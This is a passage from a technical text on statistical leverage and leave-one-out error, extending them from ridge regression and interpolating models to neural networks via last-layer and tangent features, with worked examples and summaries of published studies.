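Leverage also depends on the assumptions built into the model. Adding a squared term to the five-point regression allows the fitted line to bend, which raises the leverage at input 20 from 5.32 to about 150 and at input 7 from 0.38 to 0.95. The curve predicts 11.5 at input 20, so if the truth is 8, the squared error is 12. The forecast squared error is now about 60, so it no longer understates the actual error. The straight-line model assumed zero curvature, so its leverage included no uncertainty about curvature. Once the model has to estimate curvature from five points, that uncertainty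 becomes part of the variance that leverage measures.

An analyst can use this as a check by adding terms that the true relation could plausibly contain and seeing which deployment cases gain the most leverage. Five examples don't allow many such terms, because a model with five coefficients would leave no residuals to estimate the noise from.

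## Models with more parameters than training examples

Many modern models have at least as many coefficients as training examples, often far more, and fit every training outcome exactly. A model with such an exact fit is called an interpolator.

Most of the tools described so far fail for an interpolator. Every leverage is 1 and every residual is 0, so the leave-one-out formula e_i/(1 − h_i) becomes 0/0 for every example, and the usual estimate of σ² is no longer available for the forecast σ²(1 + h_0).

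When coefficients outnumber examples, X'X has no inverse and infinitely many choices of b fit the data exactly. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. Gradient descent reaches the same solution if it starts from zero. Choosing the minimum-norm solution still gives a definite prediction for an example left out of the fit, so the leave-one-out error exists even though the formula for it doesn't work here.

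### Ridge leverage

One repair is to add a penalty. Ridge regression minimizes the sum of squared residuals plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients. Adding λ to the diagonal of X'X makes it invertible, and the hat matrix becomes

H_λ = X(X'X + λI)^-1 X'

The singular value decomposition of X shows what the penalty does. It finds perpendicular directions in the space of inputs and gives each a singular value d_j, whose square is the total squared spread of the training inputs along that direction. It also gives each example a coordinate u_ij, and the squares of these coordinates sum to 1 over the examples. The leverage of example i under ridge regression, its ridge leverage, is

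h_i(λ) = Σ_j u_ij² · d_j² / (d_j² + λ)

In least squares, λ is zero and each direction adds exactly one to the sum of the leverages. With a ridge penalty, direction j adds d_j²/(d_j² + λ), which falls from nearly one toward zero as the data's spread along that direction gets smaller relative to λ. The sum of these fractions is the effective degrees of freedom of the ridge fit.

The earlier example with two nearly identical features had squared singular values of 1,990 and 10. With λ = 10 the shares are 0.995 and 0.5, so the model behaves as if it had about 1.5 free coefficients.

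The leave-one-out formula e_i/(1 − h_i) is still exact with ridge leverages. The earlier argument from the definition of leverage still applies, because the fitted values are still linear in the outcomes and the penalty does not depend on the outcomes.

For a new input, however, two quantities that are equal in least squares differ under the ridge penalty. One is the ridge version of the leverage formula, x_0(X'X + λI)^-1 x_0'. The other is the sum of the squared weights on the training outcomes, which still gives the variance of the prediction when multiplied by σ². At the input (1, −1), which breaks the correlation between the two features, both equal 0.2 in least squares. With λ = 10, the ridge formula gives 0.1 and the sum of squared weights is 0.05.

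The difference comes from bias, which the sum of squared weights leaves out and the ridge formula includes at an assumed size. Ridge regression halves the coefficient along (1, −1), so if the outcome depends only on the first feature, with a coefficient of 1, the average prediction at (1, −1) is 0.5 instead of 1. If the true coefficients were random draws with mean zero and variance σ²/λ, σ² times the ridge formula would be the expected squared error from noise and shrinkage together, excluding the new case's own noise.

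### The leave-one-out error of an interpolator

Ridge regression also leads to a formula for the interpolator, as the limit when λ goes to zero. It is easiest to derive with the kernel matrix K, an n × n table of similarities between training inputs. For a linear model K = XX', so each entry is the product of two rows of inputs. Other similarity functions give curved fits that correspond to linear models with very many features, sometimes infinitely many. In terms of K the hat matrix is K(K + λI)^-1, and subtracting it from the identity leaves

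I − H_λ = λ(K + λI)^-1

The residuals are this matrix times y, and 1 − h_i is its i-th diagonal entry. Both contain the factor λ, which cancels in the ratio:

e_(i) = [(K + λI)^-1 y]_i / [(K + λI)^-1]_ii

Nothing now prevents λ from going to zero, provided that K has an inverse:

e_(i) = (K^-1 y)_i / (K^-1)_ii

The kernel in the five-point example defines the similarity of two inputs as the smaller of the two. The minimum-norm interpolator starts at zero for input 0, joins the points with straight segments, and stays flat after the last point.

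| Example | Input | Outcome | (K^-1 y)_i | (K^-1)_ii | Leave-one-out residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | −0.67 | 1.17 | −0.57 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 4 |

The last column is easy to check. Without the third example, the segment from (2, 2) to (4, 4) passes through 3 at input 3, where the outcome is 4. Without the fifth example, the curve stays flat at 4, and the outcome is 8. The mean squared leave-one-out residual is 3.87, compared with 0.51 for the straight line. Generalized cross-validation has a limit too, the mean square of the (K^-1 y)_i divided by the squared mean of the (K^-1)_ii. That limit is 1.20 here, because generalized cross-validation again gives very little weight to the fifth example.

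### Low variance at unfamiliar inputs

Leverage can mislead badly once a model interpolates, as this interpolator's weights show. At input 7, midway between the training inputs 4 and 10, the prediction is the average of the two neighboring outcomes, so its squared weights sum to 0.5, compared with 1 at every training input. Judged by variance alone, the middle of the widest gap therefore seems safer than any training input.

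At input 20 the prediction is the fifth outcome, so the sum is 1, compared with a leverage of 5.32 for the straight line. Whether the interpolator is more accurate there depends on the true relation. If the relation flattens at 8, as in the earlier example, the interpolator is exactly right and the line is off by 6.88. The interpolator is off by the same amount if the relation continues along the fitted line.

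When a model has more parameters than training examples, a new input can even have a sum of zero. Suppose the only two training inputs are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the new input is (1, −1, 1), which is perpendicular to both. The minimum-norm linear model predicts 0 there whatever the training outcomes were, so the prediction has zero variance even though the training data contain no information about that direction. The ridge formula gives 3/λ for the same input, which grows without limit as the penalty λ shrinks toward zero. That makes it the better choice for finding unfamiliar inputs, although its value depends heavily on λ.

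If the linear model is correct, least squares with fewer coefficients than examples is unbiased at every input. Even with a correct model, the minimum-norm interpolator is biased wherever the outcome depends on a direction that the training inputs don't cover.

### Leave-one-out error on image data

In *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022) tested the kernel formulas on image classification. They retrained only the top layer of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, using 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Retraining the top layer by least squares is a linear regression on the activations below it.

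| Network | Test accuracy | Leave-one-out accuracy | Test accuracy, random weights below | Leave-one-out accuracy, random weights below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 67.2% | 67.5% | 37.7% | 37.1% |
| AlexNet | 57.6% | 58.2% | 24.2% | 23.7% |
| VGG16 | 56.6% | 56.8% | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 72.5% | 71.3% | 51.7% | 49.9% |

The largest difference is 1.8 percentage points. The test images come from the same collection as the training images, so each training image can reasonably serve as a test image.

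The formula also explains why error often peaks when a model has just enough coefficients to interpolate. At that point K has one eigenvalue close to zero, and the corresponding eigenvector v dominates the inverse of K. The leave-one-out residual is then approximately (v'y)/v_i, where v'y is the same for every example. The squares of the n entries of v sum to 1, so some entries are usually very small, and the corresponding examples have very large residuals. Bachmann and colleagues prove that the leave-one-out loss at this point grows at least in proportion to n if the eigenvectors of K point in random directions.

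With still more coefficients, the smallest eigenvalue moves away from zero and the error falls again. This pattern of a peak at the interpolation threshold followed by a second decline is called double descent. In an experiment with random features and 5,000 handwritten digits, the test error and the leave-one-out error both peaked at about 5,000 features.

### Degrees of freedom that differ between interpolators

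If the error falls as coefficients are added, the number of coefficients is a poor measure of how much a model overfits. The classical effective degrees of freedom are also a poor measure, because they equal n for every interpolator.

Patil and colleagues trace the problem to fixed-X error, the error on fresh outcomes at the training inputs. An interpolator predicts the training outcome at each of these inputs, so its expected squared error is 2σ², the expected squared difference between two independent outcomes at the same input. The model's behavior between the training inputs doesn't affect this value, so a smooth interpolator and a wildly oscillating one have the same fixed-X error.

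Their replacement uses random-X error, where the inputs are new as well, and takes least squares as the unit of measurement. For a correct least-squares model with d normally distributed inputs, the expected gap between random-X error and training error is

σ² · (d/n + d/(n − d − 1))

To measure any other model, the analyst estimates its gap and finds the d for which least squares would have the same gap. This d, the model's random-X degrees of freedom, lies between 0 and n − 1 and need not be a whole number. With 100 training examples, least squares with 50 coefficients has a gap of 1.52σ². An interpolator has no training error, so its gap equals its error on new cases. If that error is 1.52σ², the interpolator has 50 random-X degrees of freedom instead of 100.

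One of the measure's two versions, "intrinsic" degrees of freedom, comes from training and testing the model on pure noise, so it reflects only the model's tendency to fit noise. For an interpolator whose predictions are linear in the outcomes, the gap on pure noise is σ²(1 + s), where s is the average sum of squared weights at new inputs. An s of 0.52 therefore corresponds to the 50 degrees of freedom above. The gap on pure noise is at least σ² for any interpolator, so when n is 100, its intrinsic degrees of freedom are at least about 38.

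"Emergent" degrees of freedom are computed from the real outcomes. For linear interpolators, they also include the average squared bias at new inputs, the M_0² of the earlier decomposition. This makes them more complete but less useful for forecasting error on new cases, because computing them already requires an estimate of that error, usually from cross-validation.

In a simulation with 100 examples and up to 300 features, the classical measure of degrees of freedom rose to 100 and stayed there, while the intrinsic measure fell once the features outnumbered the examples. The model with the lowest error had more features than examples but relatively few random-X degrees of freedom.

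Less complex models don't always predict better. Patil and colleagues compared ridge regression, random forests and nearest-neighbor prediction, which averages the outcomes of the closest training examples. On data from a linear model, ridge regression predicted best but had far more emergent degrees of freedom than nearest neighbors. On data designed to favor random forests, the forest predicted best and had the most emergent degrees of freedom.

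They also isolate the part of the measure due to covariate shift. They compute the degrees of freedom four times, for real outcomes and for pure noise, each with and without a shift in the test inputs. They then average the increase that the shift causes for real outcomes and the increase it causes for pure noise, and attribute that average to covariate shift. The averaging rule comes from Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a total among several causes.

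The test again used a linear model with 200 examples and 100 inputs, with the test inputs rescaled and shifted. Nearest neighbors had the smallest intrinsic part and ridge regression the smallest part due to bias, as expected when the truth is linear. Random forests had the smallest part due to covariate shift, probably because a forest predicts averages of training outcomes, which cannot go far beyond the observed range. But the scale flattens near its upper end, so the same increase in error adds fewer degrees of freedom to a model that already has many. A small part due to covariate shift is therefore weak evidence that a model will be accurate after the shift.

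### Effective parameters at the inputs that matter

A simpler measure appeared a year earlier. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, define the effective number of parameters for any chosen set of inputs as

n × (average sum of squared weights over those inputs)

For least squares at the training inputs, the measure equals the number of coefficients, and for a prediction that averages the k nearest of n training examples, it equals n/k. Dividing n by the measure gives an effective number of neighbors, which is Huber's equivalent number of observations applied to the average leverage of a batch.

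Every interpolator has n effective parameters at its training inputs, where n is the number of training examples. The number varies at other inputs, because an interpolator can average over several training outcomes there. For example, the five-point interpolator has 5 effective parameters at its training inputs and 2.5 at input 7.

Curth and colleagues used the measure to reinterpret double descent. In one experiment they fitted linear regressions to 10,000 handwritten digits, with random transformations of the pixels as features. They proved that once features outnumber training examples, the minimum-norm fit is the same as ordinary least squares on n combinations of the features, where n is the number of examples. More features then improve those combinations without increasing the number of coefficients to estimate.

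They then varied the number of combinations and the number of extra features separately. Adding combinations gave the familiar U-shaped error curve, and adding extra features only lowered the error. The error peaked wherever they switched from adding one to the other, even when the model did not interpolate there. When they plotted test error against the effective number of parameters at the test inputs, the curve with the second descent became U-shaped.

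The definition can be applied to a batch of deployment inputs as well as to a test set, and it requires no new outcomes. But it measures only variance. In the experiments, adding features lowered the error even when the effective number of parameters stayed the same, so that number alone does not determine the error.

### Predicting the error of linear models on network features

All these measures were tested mainly on small models or simulations. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) asked whether any formula could use only the training data to predict the error of linear models built from large image networks. They used ridge regression on tangent features, the gradients of a network's output with respect to its weights. The networks were ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, four trained on ImageNet and one with random weights.

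These linear models approximate the networks reasonably well. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of photographs, the linear model misclassified 19.0 percent of test images, compared with 15.9 percent for a network with all its weights retrained. A linear model on the last layer's activations misclassified 33.9 percent.

For each combination of network and dataset, Wei and colleagues varied the number of training examples and the penalty, and compared the actual mean squared error with three predictions. The first was generalized cross-validation, with the average ridge leverage in place of k/n. The second used only the singular values of the features, plus a signal strength and a noise level fitted to the actual errors. The third used the size of the coefficients, as many theoretical bounds do. The table gives each prediction's correlation with the actual error.

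| Dataset and network | Generalized cross-validation | Singular values only | Coefficient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 with random weights | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

Over 90 percent of the predictions from generalized cross-validation were within 0.09 of the actual error, in both relative and absolute terms, so the high correlation doesn't conceal a large constant error. The predictions were least accurate for small penalties, where the model comes close to interpolating. Wei and colleagues also prove a bound on the predictions' error under an assumption from random matrix theory. The bound shrinks with more examples but grows as the penalty approaches zero, so it doesn't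 cover exact interpolation.

Leverage, like the singular values, depends only on the inputs, so the failure of predictions based on singular values matters for leverage too. Wei and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet produce features with more effective dimensions than random networks do, which should make prediction harder. Yet the trained features predict better, because the directions in which these features vary most line up better with the outcomes. Measures computed only from the inputs miss this alignment, but generalized cross-validation captures it through the training error.

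The test images in these experiments came from the same distribution as the training images. Like PRESS, generalized cross-validation gives the same estimate before and after a shift. Wei and colleagues mention natural covariate shifts only as a subject for future work.

### Covariate shift with excess parameters

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) analyzes such shifts for a network with one hidden layer. The hidden layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer. The inputs are normally distributed, with different covariance matrices in training and testing, and the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus noise. The analysis lets the numbers of training examples, input variables and hidden units grow together.

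One paper proves that beyond the interpolation threshold, adding hidden units never increases the error on the shifted inputs, or that error's bias or variance. The paper calls this enhanced robustness to covariate shift.

They also find an exact linear relation between error before and after the shift, across interpolators with different numbers of hidden units and no ridge penalty. The relation fails for models below the interpolation threshold. Recht and colleagues had found a matching pattern in real data. A classifier that gains one percentage point on the CIFAR-10 test set tends to gain about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version. If the relation holds, an analyst can choose between large models by their error on ordinary test data, but predicting the error after the shift also requires the line's slope and intercept, which depend on the shift.

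If the analyst tunes the penalty on the shifted distribution, the peak at the threshold disappears and adding parameters never hurts performance. In practice, analysts usually tune it on the training distribution, and a peak remains on the shifted data.

Zane's Berkeley dissertation, *Veridical Deep Learning in Hard Regimes* (2026), distinguishes shifts that help from shifts that hurt. The relevant chapter, joint work with Mallinar, Frei and Yu, studies minimum-norm linear interpolators whose inputs have k high-variance directions (the signal) and a long tail of low-variance directions. Under the right conditions, the tail absorbs the training noise and acts like a ridge penalty, so the model can fit noisy outcomes exactly and still predict well.

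Suppose a shift multiplies the variance of every signal direction by α and of every tail direction by β. Up to constant factors, the variance of the predictions is then

σ² · (α · k/n + β · n/R)

where R measures how many tail directions there are and how evenly the variance is spread over them. If they all have equal variance, R is simply their number. Without a shift α and β are both 1. The expression in brackets approximates the average sum of squared weights over the deployment inputs, and an analyst who has those inputs can compute that average directly.

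The table gives the formula's values for one of Zane's simulated settings, with 60 examples and 10 signal directions, at two numbers of inputs. The values are in units of σ² and omit the constant factors.

| Shift | 160 inputs, before | After | 3,010 inputs, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal variance doubled, tail cut to a tenth | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Signal variance cut to a tenth, tail doubled | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

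With 160 inputs, the tail contributes most of the variance, so shrinking it helps even though the signal variance doubles. With 3,010 inputs, the tail contributes little of it, and the same shift hurts, as it would in ordinary regression. The error after the shift is still lower with more inputs in both rows. Simulations of this setting also showed that a shift can help a model with fewer inputs and hurt one with more.

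Extra inputs protect only against shifts in the tail. As R grows, β can grow almost in proportion to R/n while the variance still vanishes. The limit on α depends on n/k and is unaffected by the number of tail directions.

Zane tested these predictions on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Blurring the test images, which reduces the variance of their pixels, lowered the interpolator's error below its level on the original images. Adding random noise, which increases the variance in the tail, raised the error. When the test images were both blurred and noisy, the result depended on the size of the training set. With 500 training images, far fewer than the 3,072 pixel values per image, the combined corruption still reduced the error. With 2,000, the noise in the tail outweighed the benefit of blurring.

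These results concern variance, but Zane's analysis includes two other terms. The first is the error from any change in the true coefficients between training and deployment, which is the same however many parameters the model has. The second is a bias from tail directions that affect the outcome. The interpolator learns almost nothing about their coefficients, so this bias grows with β, and adding more tail directions does not remove it. Zane found the bias negligible in simulations where the tail was small and mostly noise, but a shift that makes rare, important features common would violate that condition.

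Neural networks followed the theory only when their inputs had many dimensions. Zane trained three-layer networks on 200 simulated examples until they almost interpolated. With 2,000 inputs per example, the shifts that are beneficial according to the theory lowered the error, and the harmful ones raised it. With 20 inputs, both kinds of shift gave higher errors than the training distribution, although the beneficial kind raised the error less. Widening the hidden layers from 512 to 2,048 units did not change this pattern. The 20-input networks already had far more weights than examples, so having more weights than examples does not by itself make a network behave like a high-dimensional linear interpolator.

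## Defining leverage for a neural network

A neural network passes its inputs through several layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by parameters and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the results. Training adjusts the parameters of all layers together until the network's output fits the training outcomes.

In least squares, leverage measures three things: how much a fitted value changes when its own outcome changes, how concentrated a prediction's weights on the training outcomes are, and how far an input lies from the training data. With a ridge penalty, the last two already differ for new inputs. In a neural network all three differ, and "leverage" may refer to any of at least four quantities, depending on the paper.

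### Why a network has no single hat matrix

A network with one hidden unit can show the difficulty. The unit's output z is 0 for inputs below a threshold c and 1 for inputs above it. The prediction is a + bz, and training chooses a, b and c to minimize the squared error. On the five-point data the best threshold lies between 4 and 10, so the network predicts 3 for the first four examples and 8 for the fifth. Treating z as a given input makes this an ordinary regression, with a leverage of 0.25 for each of the first four examples and 1 for the fifth.

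If the fifth outcome falls from 8 to 7, its fitted value also falls to 7, as a leverage of 1 implies. If the outcome falls to 6 instead, the best threshold moves to between 2 and 3. The fifth example then shares its prediction with the third and fourth, and its fitted value drops to 4.67. The outcome has changed by 2 and the fitted value by 3.33, a ratio of 1.67. In least squares, this ratio is the same for a change of any size and never exceeds 1.

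The jump happens because z is a learned feature, so changing an outcome changes X. A hat matrix X(X'X)^-1 X' requires an X that stays fixed when the outcomes change.

Every threshold between 4 and 10 fits the original five examples equally well, so the threshold the network learns also depends on the random starting point of training. At input 7, the network predicts 3 from some starting points and 8 from others. Larger networks also start from random parameters, and they usually see the examples in random order.

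Even for a linear model, the effective degrees of freedom depend on when training stops. Gradient descent first fits the directions in which the inputs vary most. With step size η, direction j contributes 1 − (1 − ηd_j²)^t to the effective degrees of freedom after t steps, where d_j² is its squared singular value. In the earlier example of two nearly identical features, the squared singular values were 1,990 and 10. With a step size of 1/1,990, that model has 1.40 effective degrees of freedom after 100 steps and 1.99 after 1,000.

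### Changing a label and retraining

The most direct definition keeps the idea of sensitivity and drops the matrix. Ye proposed it in 1998 under the name generalized degrees of freedom. If μ_i is the true mean of outcome i, then

h_i = ∂E(ŷ_i) / ∂μ_i

where E averages over the noise in all the outcomes. The sum of the h_i is the generalized degrees of freedom. For normal noise with variance σ², h_i equals Cov(y_i, ŷ_i)/σ², so this sum is the same effective degrees of freedom that appears in Efron's optimism theorem.

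Averaging over noise changes the total. *Computing AIC for black-box models using Generalised Degrees of Freedom* (2016) gives the total as the sum of the derivatives ∂ŷ_i/∂y_i. For the threshold network, these derivatives sum to exactly 2 wherever they exist, as if the network had only the parameters a and b. The average over noise also includes the jumps, so Ye's total is above 2 and reflects the search for c.

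A yes-or-no label can't change by a small amount, so Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, flip labels between 0 and 1. They flip a few at random, retrain the network, record its predictions, and repeat with other labels until they have flipped each one once. After many passes through the labels, they regress each example's prediction on its own label, and the slope is their estimate of h_i. They flip only a few labels at a time because flipping many would destroy the signal in the data.

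This method takes too much computation for large networks. One of their setups had 200 examples and a network with 26 parameters. With 100 rounds, flipping one label at a time takes 20,000 training runs, and flipping 20 at a time takes 1,000. For a network that trains in a day, even 1,000 runs would take almost three years on the same hardware.

Training involves randomness, so two runs on identical labels give different predictions, and an analyst needs many runs to isolate the effect of flipping a label. A flip is also the largest change a label can undergo, and its effect per unit of change may differ from that of a small change.

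The measure needs no assumption about the form of the model or the distribution of the outcomes. Zhou and Landsittel found that it agreed with a count of effective parameters from cross-validation only when the fitted model described the data well. When the model described the data poorly, the cross-validation measure became less stable. An earlier paper, *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks* (2016), extended the perturbation idea to deep classifiers and pointed out that their degrees of freedom need not equal the number of parameters.

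A deployment case has no training label to flip. The analyst could still record the model's prediction for that case in every run and regress it on each training label, which would estimate a row of weights like those in H_o. But the sum of the squared estimates would be too high on average, because positive and negative errors don't cancel once squared.

### Pregibon's leverage for logistic regression

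Classifiers usually output probabilities, and leverage has a closed formula for the simplest of them, logistic regression. The model sets the log-odds of a "yes", log(p/(1 − p)), equal to x b. *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (Pregibon, 1981) derives measures of leverage and influence from quantities the fitting program already computes, so they take little extra computation.

At the fitted coefficients, X'(y − p) = 0. If outcome i rises by a small amount δ, the coefficients must change by (X'WX)^-1 x_i'δ to restore this equation, where W is a diagonal matrix with entries p_i(1 − p_i). Multiplying by x_i gives the change in the example's log-odds, and multiplying again by p_i(1 − p_i) gives the change in its probability. Per unit of δ this is

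h_i = p_i(1 − p_i) · x_i (X'WX)^-1 x_i'

As Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) point out in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, the formula is therefore still a sensitivity, ∂p_i/∂y_i. Without a penalty, the leverages still sum to the number of coefficients.

The sensitivity is exact only for infinitesimal changes, but real labels change by a whole unit. Rodríguez explains in *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data* that deletion formulas borrowed from linear regression are also approximations when applied to logistic regression. Logistic regression is fitted by repeated weighted least squares, and the formulas describe only the first step after a deletion.

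A more serious problem is the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.0099 at p = 0.99, about 25 times smaller. An example that the model predicts confidently therefore appears to have almost no leverage, wherever it lies. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* warns that leverage is a poor guide to distance when the fitted probability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9.

Suppose a training set has 50 examples with input −1, 15 of them labeled "yes", and 50 with input 1, 35 of them labeled "yes". The fitted probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, and each example has a leverage of 0.02. At input 6, far outside the data, the model predicts a probability of 0.994, and the same formula gives a leverage of 0.011, about half that of a training example. Without the factor p(1 − p), the formula gives the variance of the fitted log-odds, which is 18.5 times as large at input 6 as at input 1.

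Both numbers are correct, one as a measure of uncertainty in the probability and the other as a measure of uncertainty in the log-odds. If the logistic curve holds out to input 6, a 95 percent interval for the probability there runs from about 0.92 to 0.9995, so the probability can't move much even though the log-odds are quite uncertain. But the small leverage relies on the model's extrapolated confidence being correct, which the analyst needs to check after a shift. The unweighted version is therefore better for finding unfamiliar inputs.

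A further problem arises when a network classifier assigns every training label a probability near 1. Every entry of W is then near zero, and so is X'WX. If the inverse includes a ridge penalty, all the training leverages approach zero, even though the network has fitted every label.

### Leverage in the last-layer features

The last layer of most networks is linear. Once training ends, an analyst can treat the activations that feed it as ordinary inputs. If φ(x) is the row of these last-layer features for an input x, and Φ stacks the rows for all the training examples, then

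h_0 = φ(x_0)(Φ'Φ + λI)^-1 φ(x_0)'

which is ridge leverage with learned features. For a classifier, the factor p(1 − p) can be added as in Pregibon's formula.

This option needs far less computation than the others for a large network. According to the blog post *Leverage in High Dimensions*, the computation grows as nd² + d³ for d features and n training examples, and each new case needs one pass through the network plus about d² operations. With 512 features and 50,000 examples, the nd² term is about 13 billion multiplications, a small fraction of what training requires.

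If the earlier layers discard a property of the input, changing that property cannot raise last-layer leverage. In the threshold network, for example, the last-layer features are a constant and z, so inputs of 10, 20 and one million all have the same features and the same leverage, 1. Last-layer leverage also doesn't reflect uncertainty about the threshold. At input 7, it is 0.25 or 1, depending on where the threshold happened to land.

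The training leverages have a separate defect, which is that the earlier layers were trained on every label, including that of example i. The leave-one-out formula e_i/(1 − h_i) therefore removes the label's effect on the last layer but not its effect on the features. The leave-one-out estimate after a stepwise search, described earlier, failed for the same reason. Bachmann and colleagues largely avoided this problem because the lower layers of their networks had been trained on a different set of images.

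Dorseuil and colleagues provide a test of how much information survives. They looked for the training examples most exposed to membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data. The reference method trains 200 networks on random halves of the data. Their substitute uses one network and multiplies each example's last-layer leverage term by its squared residual. For a small image network on CIFAR-10, the top 5 percent of examples by this score contained about 62 percent of the most exposed 1 percent, compared with 54 percent for the top 5 percent by training loss alone. On CIFAR-100 the figures were about 35 and 24 percent.

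A version using all layers was slower and found fewer of the exposed examples in the two settings where it was tested. The last layer can therefore be the better practical choice even though it covers less of the network. The experiment provides little evidence about deployment inputs, though, because it ranked training examples by a score that includes their labels.

### Leverage in the tangent features

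An analyst can include every layer by replacing the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) uses this approximation to build two estimates of a prediction's variance.

They start with a network trained by squared error plus λ times the sum of its squared parameters, a penalty known in deep learning as weight decay. Let ŵ be the trained parameters. For parameters w close to ŵ,

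f_w(x) ≈ f_ŵ(x) + φ(x)(w − ŵ)

Here φ(x) is the row of tangent features, the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. Putting this approximation into the training objective gives a ridge regression whose inputs are the tangent features and whose outcomes are the network's residuals r. Its solution is

w − ŵ = F^-1(Φ'r − λŵ), with F = Φ'Φ + λI

where Φ now stacks the tangent features of the training examples. If training has reached an exact minimum, Φ'r equals λŵ and the solution is zero, so the approximation reproduces the network's own predictions. Its use is to show how those predictions would respond to different outcomes. Raising training outcome j by one unit moves the approximate prediction at x_0 by

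a_j = φ(x_0) F^-1 φ(x_j)'

These a_j correspond to a row of the hat matrix. The leverage of training example i is φ(x_i) F^-1 φ(x_i)', and the leverage of a new input x_0 is φ(x_0) F^-1 φ(x_0)'.

The first estimator, Ho (for homoscedastic, or even, noise), assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere. It multiplies the mean squared training residual by the sum of the squared weights:

Ho = σ̂² Σ a_j² = σ̂² φ(x_0) F^-1 Φ'Φ F^-1 φ(x_0)'

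A network that nearly interpolates its training data has tiny residuals, so σ̂² is too small and every estimate is too low. This doesn't change the ranking of test cases, because σ̂² is the same for all of them.

The second estimator, HeC3, allows for uneven noise. It takes its name from HC3, a variance estimator that MacKinnon and White introduced for linear regression in 1985. In the linear approximation, removing training example i changes the prediction at x_0 by a_i u_i, where u_i = e_i/(1 − h_i) is the leave-one-out residual. The estimator adds up the squares of these changes:

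HeC3 = Σ a_i² u_i²

Dividing HeC3 by the sum of the squared weights gives an average of the squared leave-one-out residuals, weighted towards the training examples with the strongest effect on the prediction. Nodet and George interpret the ratio HeC3/Ho as a measure of how noisy the data are near the test input, compared with the noise overall. Two inputs are near each other if their tangent features are similar, even if the inputs look different.

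The five-point line's only tangent features are the constant and the input, and we can compute the two estimators exactly with λ = 0.

| Input | Leverage | Ho | HeC3 | Weighted average of squared leave-one-out residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 5.32 | 0.94 | 4.66 | 0.88 |

At input 4 all the weights are equal, so the last column is PRESS/n. At inputs 10 and 20, most of HeC3 comes from the fifth example, whose leave-one-out residual is −1.0 although its ordinary residual is only −0.08. Ho is calculated from the ordinary residuals and is about five times smaller at those inputs. Rohlfs's forecast also weights squared residuals by squared hat-matrix entries, but divides each squared residual by 1 − h_i rather than by (1 − h_i)².

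Both estimators include the variance of the prediction but not the noise in the new case. HeC3 also includes one effect of misspecification, which is that a misspecified model's fit would change with the sample of training inputs even without noise. Neither includes the bias M_0, which depends on the unknown truth at the new input.

### Inverting F with EKFAC

F has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a network with ten million parameters it has 10^14 entries and takes up about 400 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Adding λ to the diagonal makes F invertible in principle, but a matrix this large is impractical to store, let alone invert.

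Nodet and George therefore use EKFAC, the eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker factorization. It simplifies Φ'Φ in stages:

1. Set all entries that link parameters in different layers to zero. This leaves one block per layer.
2. Approximate each block by the Kronecker product of two small matrices, A and B, which multiplies every entry of A by the whole of B. A describes how the activations entering the layer vary together, and B does the same for the gradients that training sends back to its outputs.
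3. Find the eigenvectors of A and B. Together they define a set of perpendicular directions for the layer's parameters.
4. Measure the actual squared spread s_j of the training examples' tangent features along each direction j, and use it in place of the spread that A and B imply.

The second stage works because the derivative for a single parameter is an incoming activation times a backpropagated gradient. The approximation treats these two factors as independent across examples. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has 10^12 entries, while A and B have a million each.

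The inverse is then easy to apply. If u_j is the unit vector along direction j, leverage becomes

h_0 = Σ (φ(x_0) u_j)² / (s_j + λ)

The middle of the HeC3 formula contains a second large matrix, which weights each training example by its squared leave-one-out residual. Nodet and George approximate this matrix in the same way. An analyst can store both approximations and reuse them for every new case. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the calculation takes minutes, whereas training ten separate networks to compare their predictions takes hours.

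If the number of training examples n is moderate, an exact calculation is possible without F. With K for the n × n matrix of products between the training examples' tangent features, k_0 for the row of products between the new input and the training examples, and k_00 for the new input's product with itself, the leverage is

h_0 = (k_00 − k_0(K + λI)^-1 k_0') / λ

*Leverage in High Dimensions* gives k_0(K + λI)^-1 k_0' as the leverage of a new point, which is wrong because the expression is zero for an input perpendicular to all the training data, whose leverage should be largest.

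### Why approximate leverages need clipping

With the exact F, every training example's leverage lies between 0 and 1, because φ(x_i) contributes to F and the leverage is computed with F's inverse. An example with unusually large tangent features also makes F unusually large in their direction. An approximate F may omit part of this contribution, and the leverage can then exceed 1.

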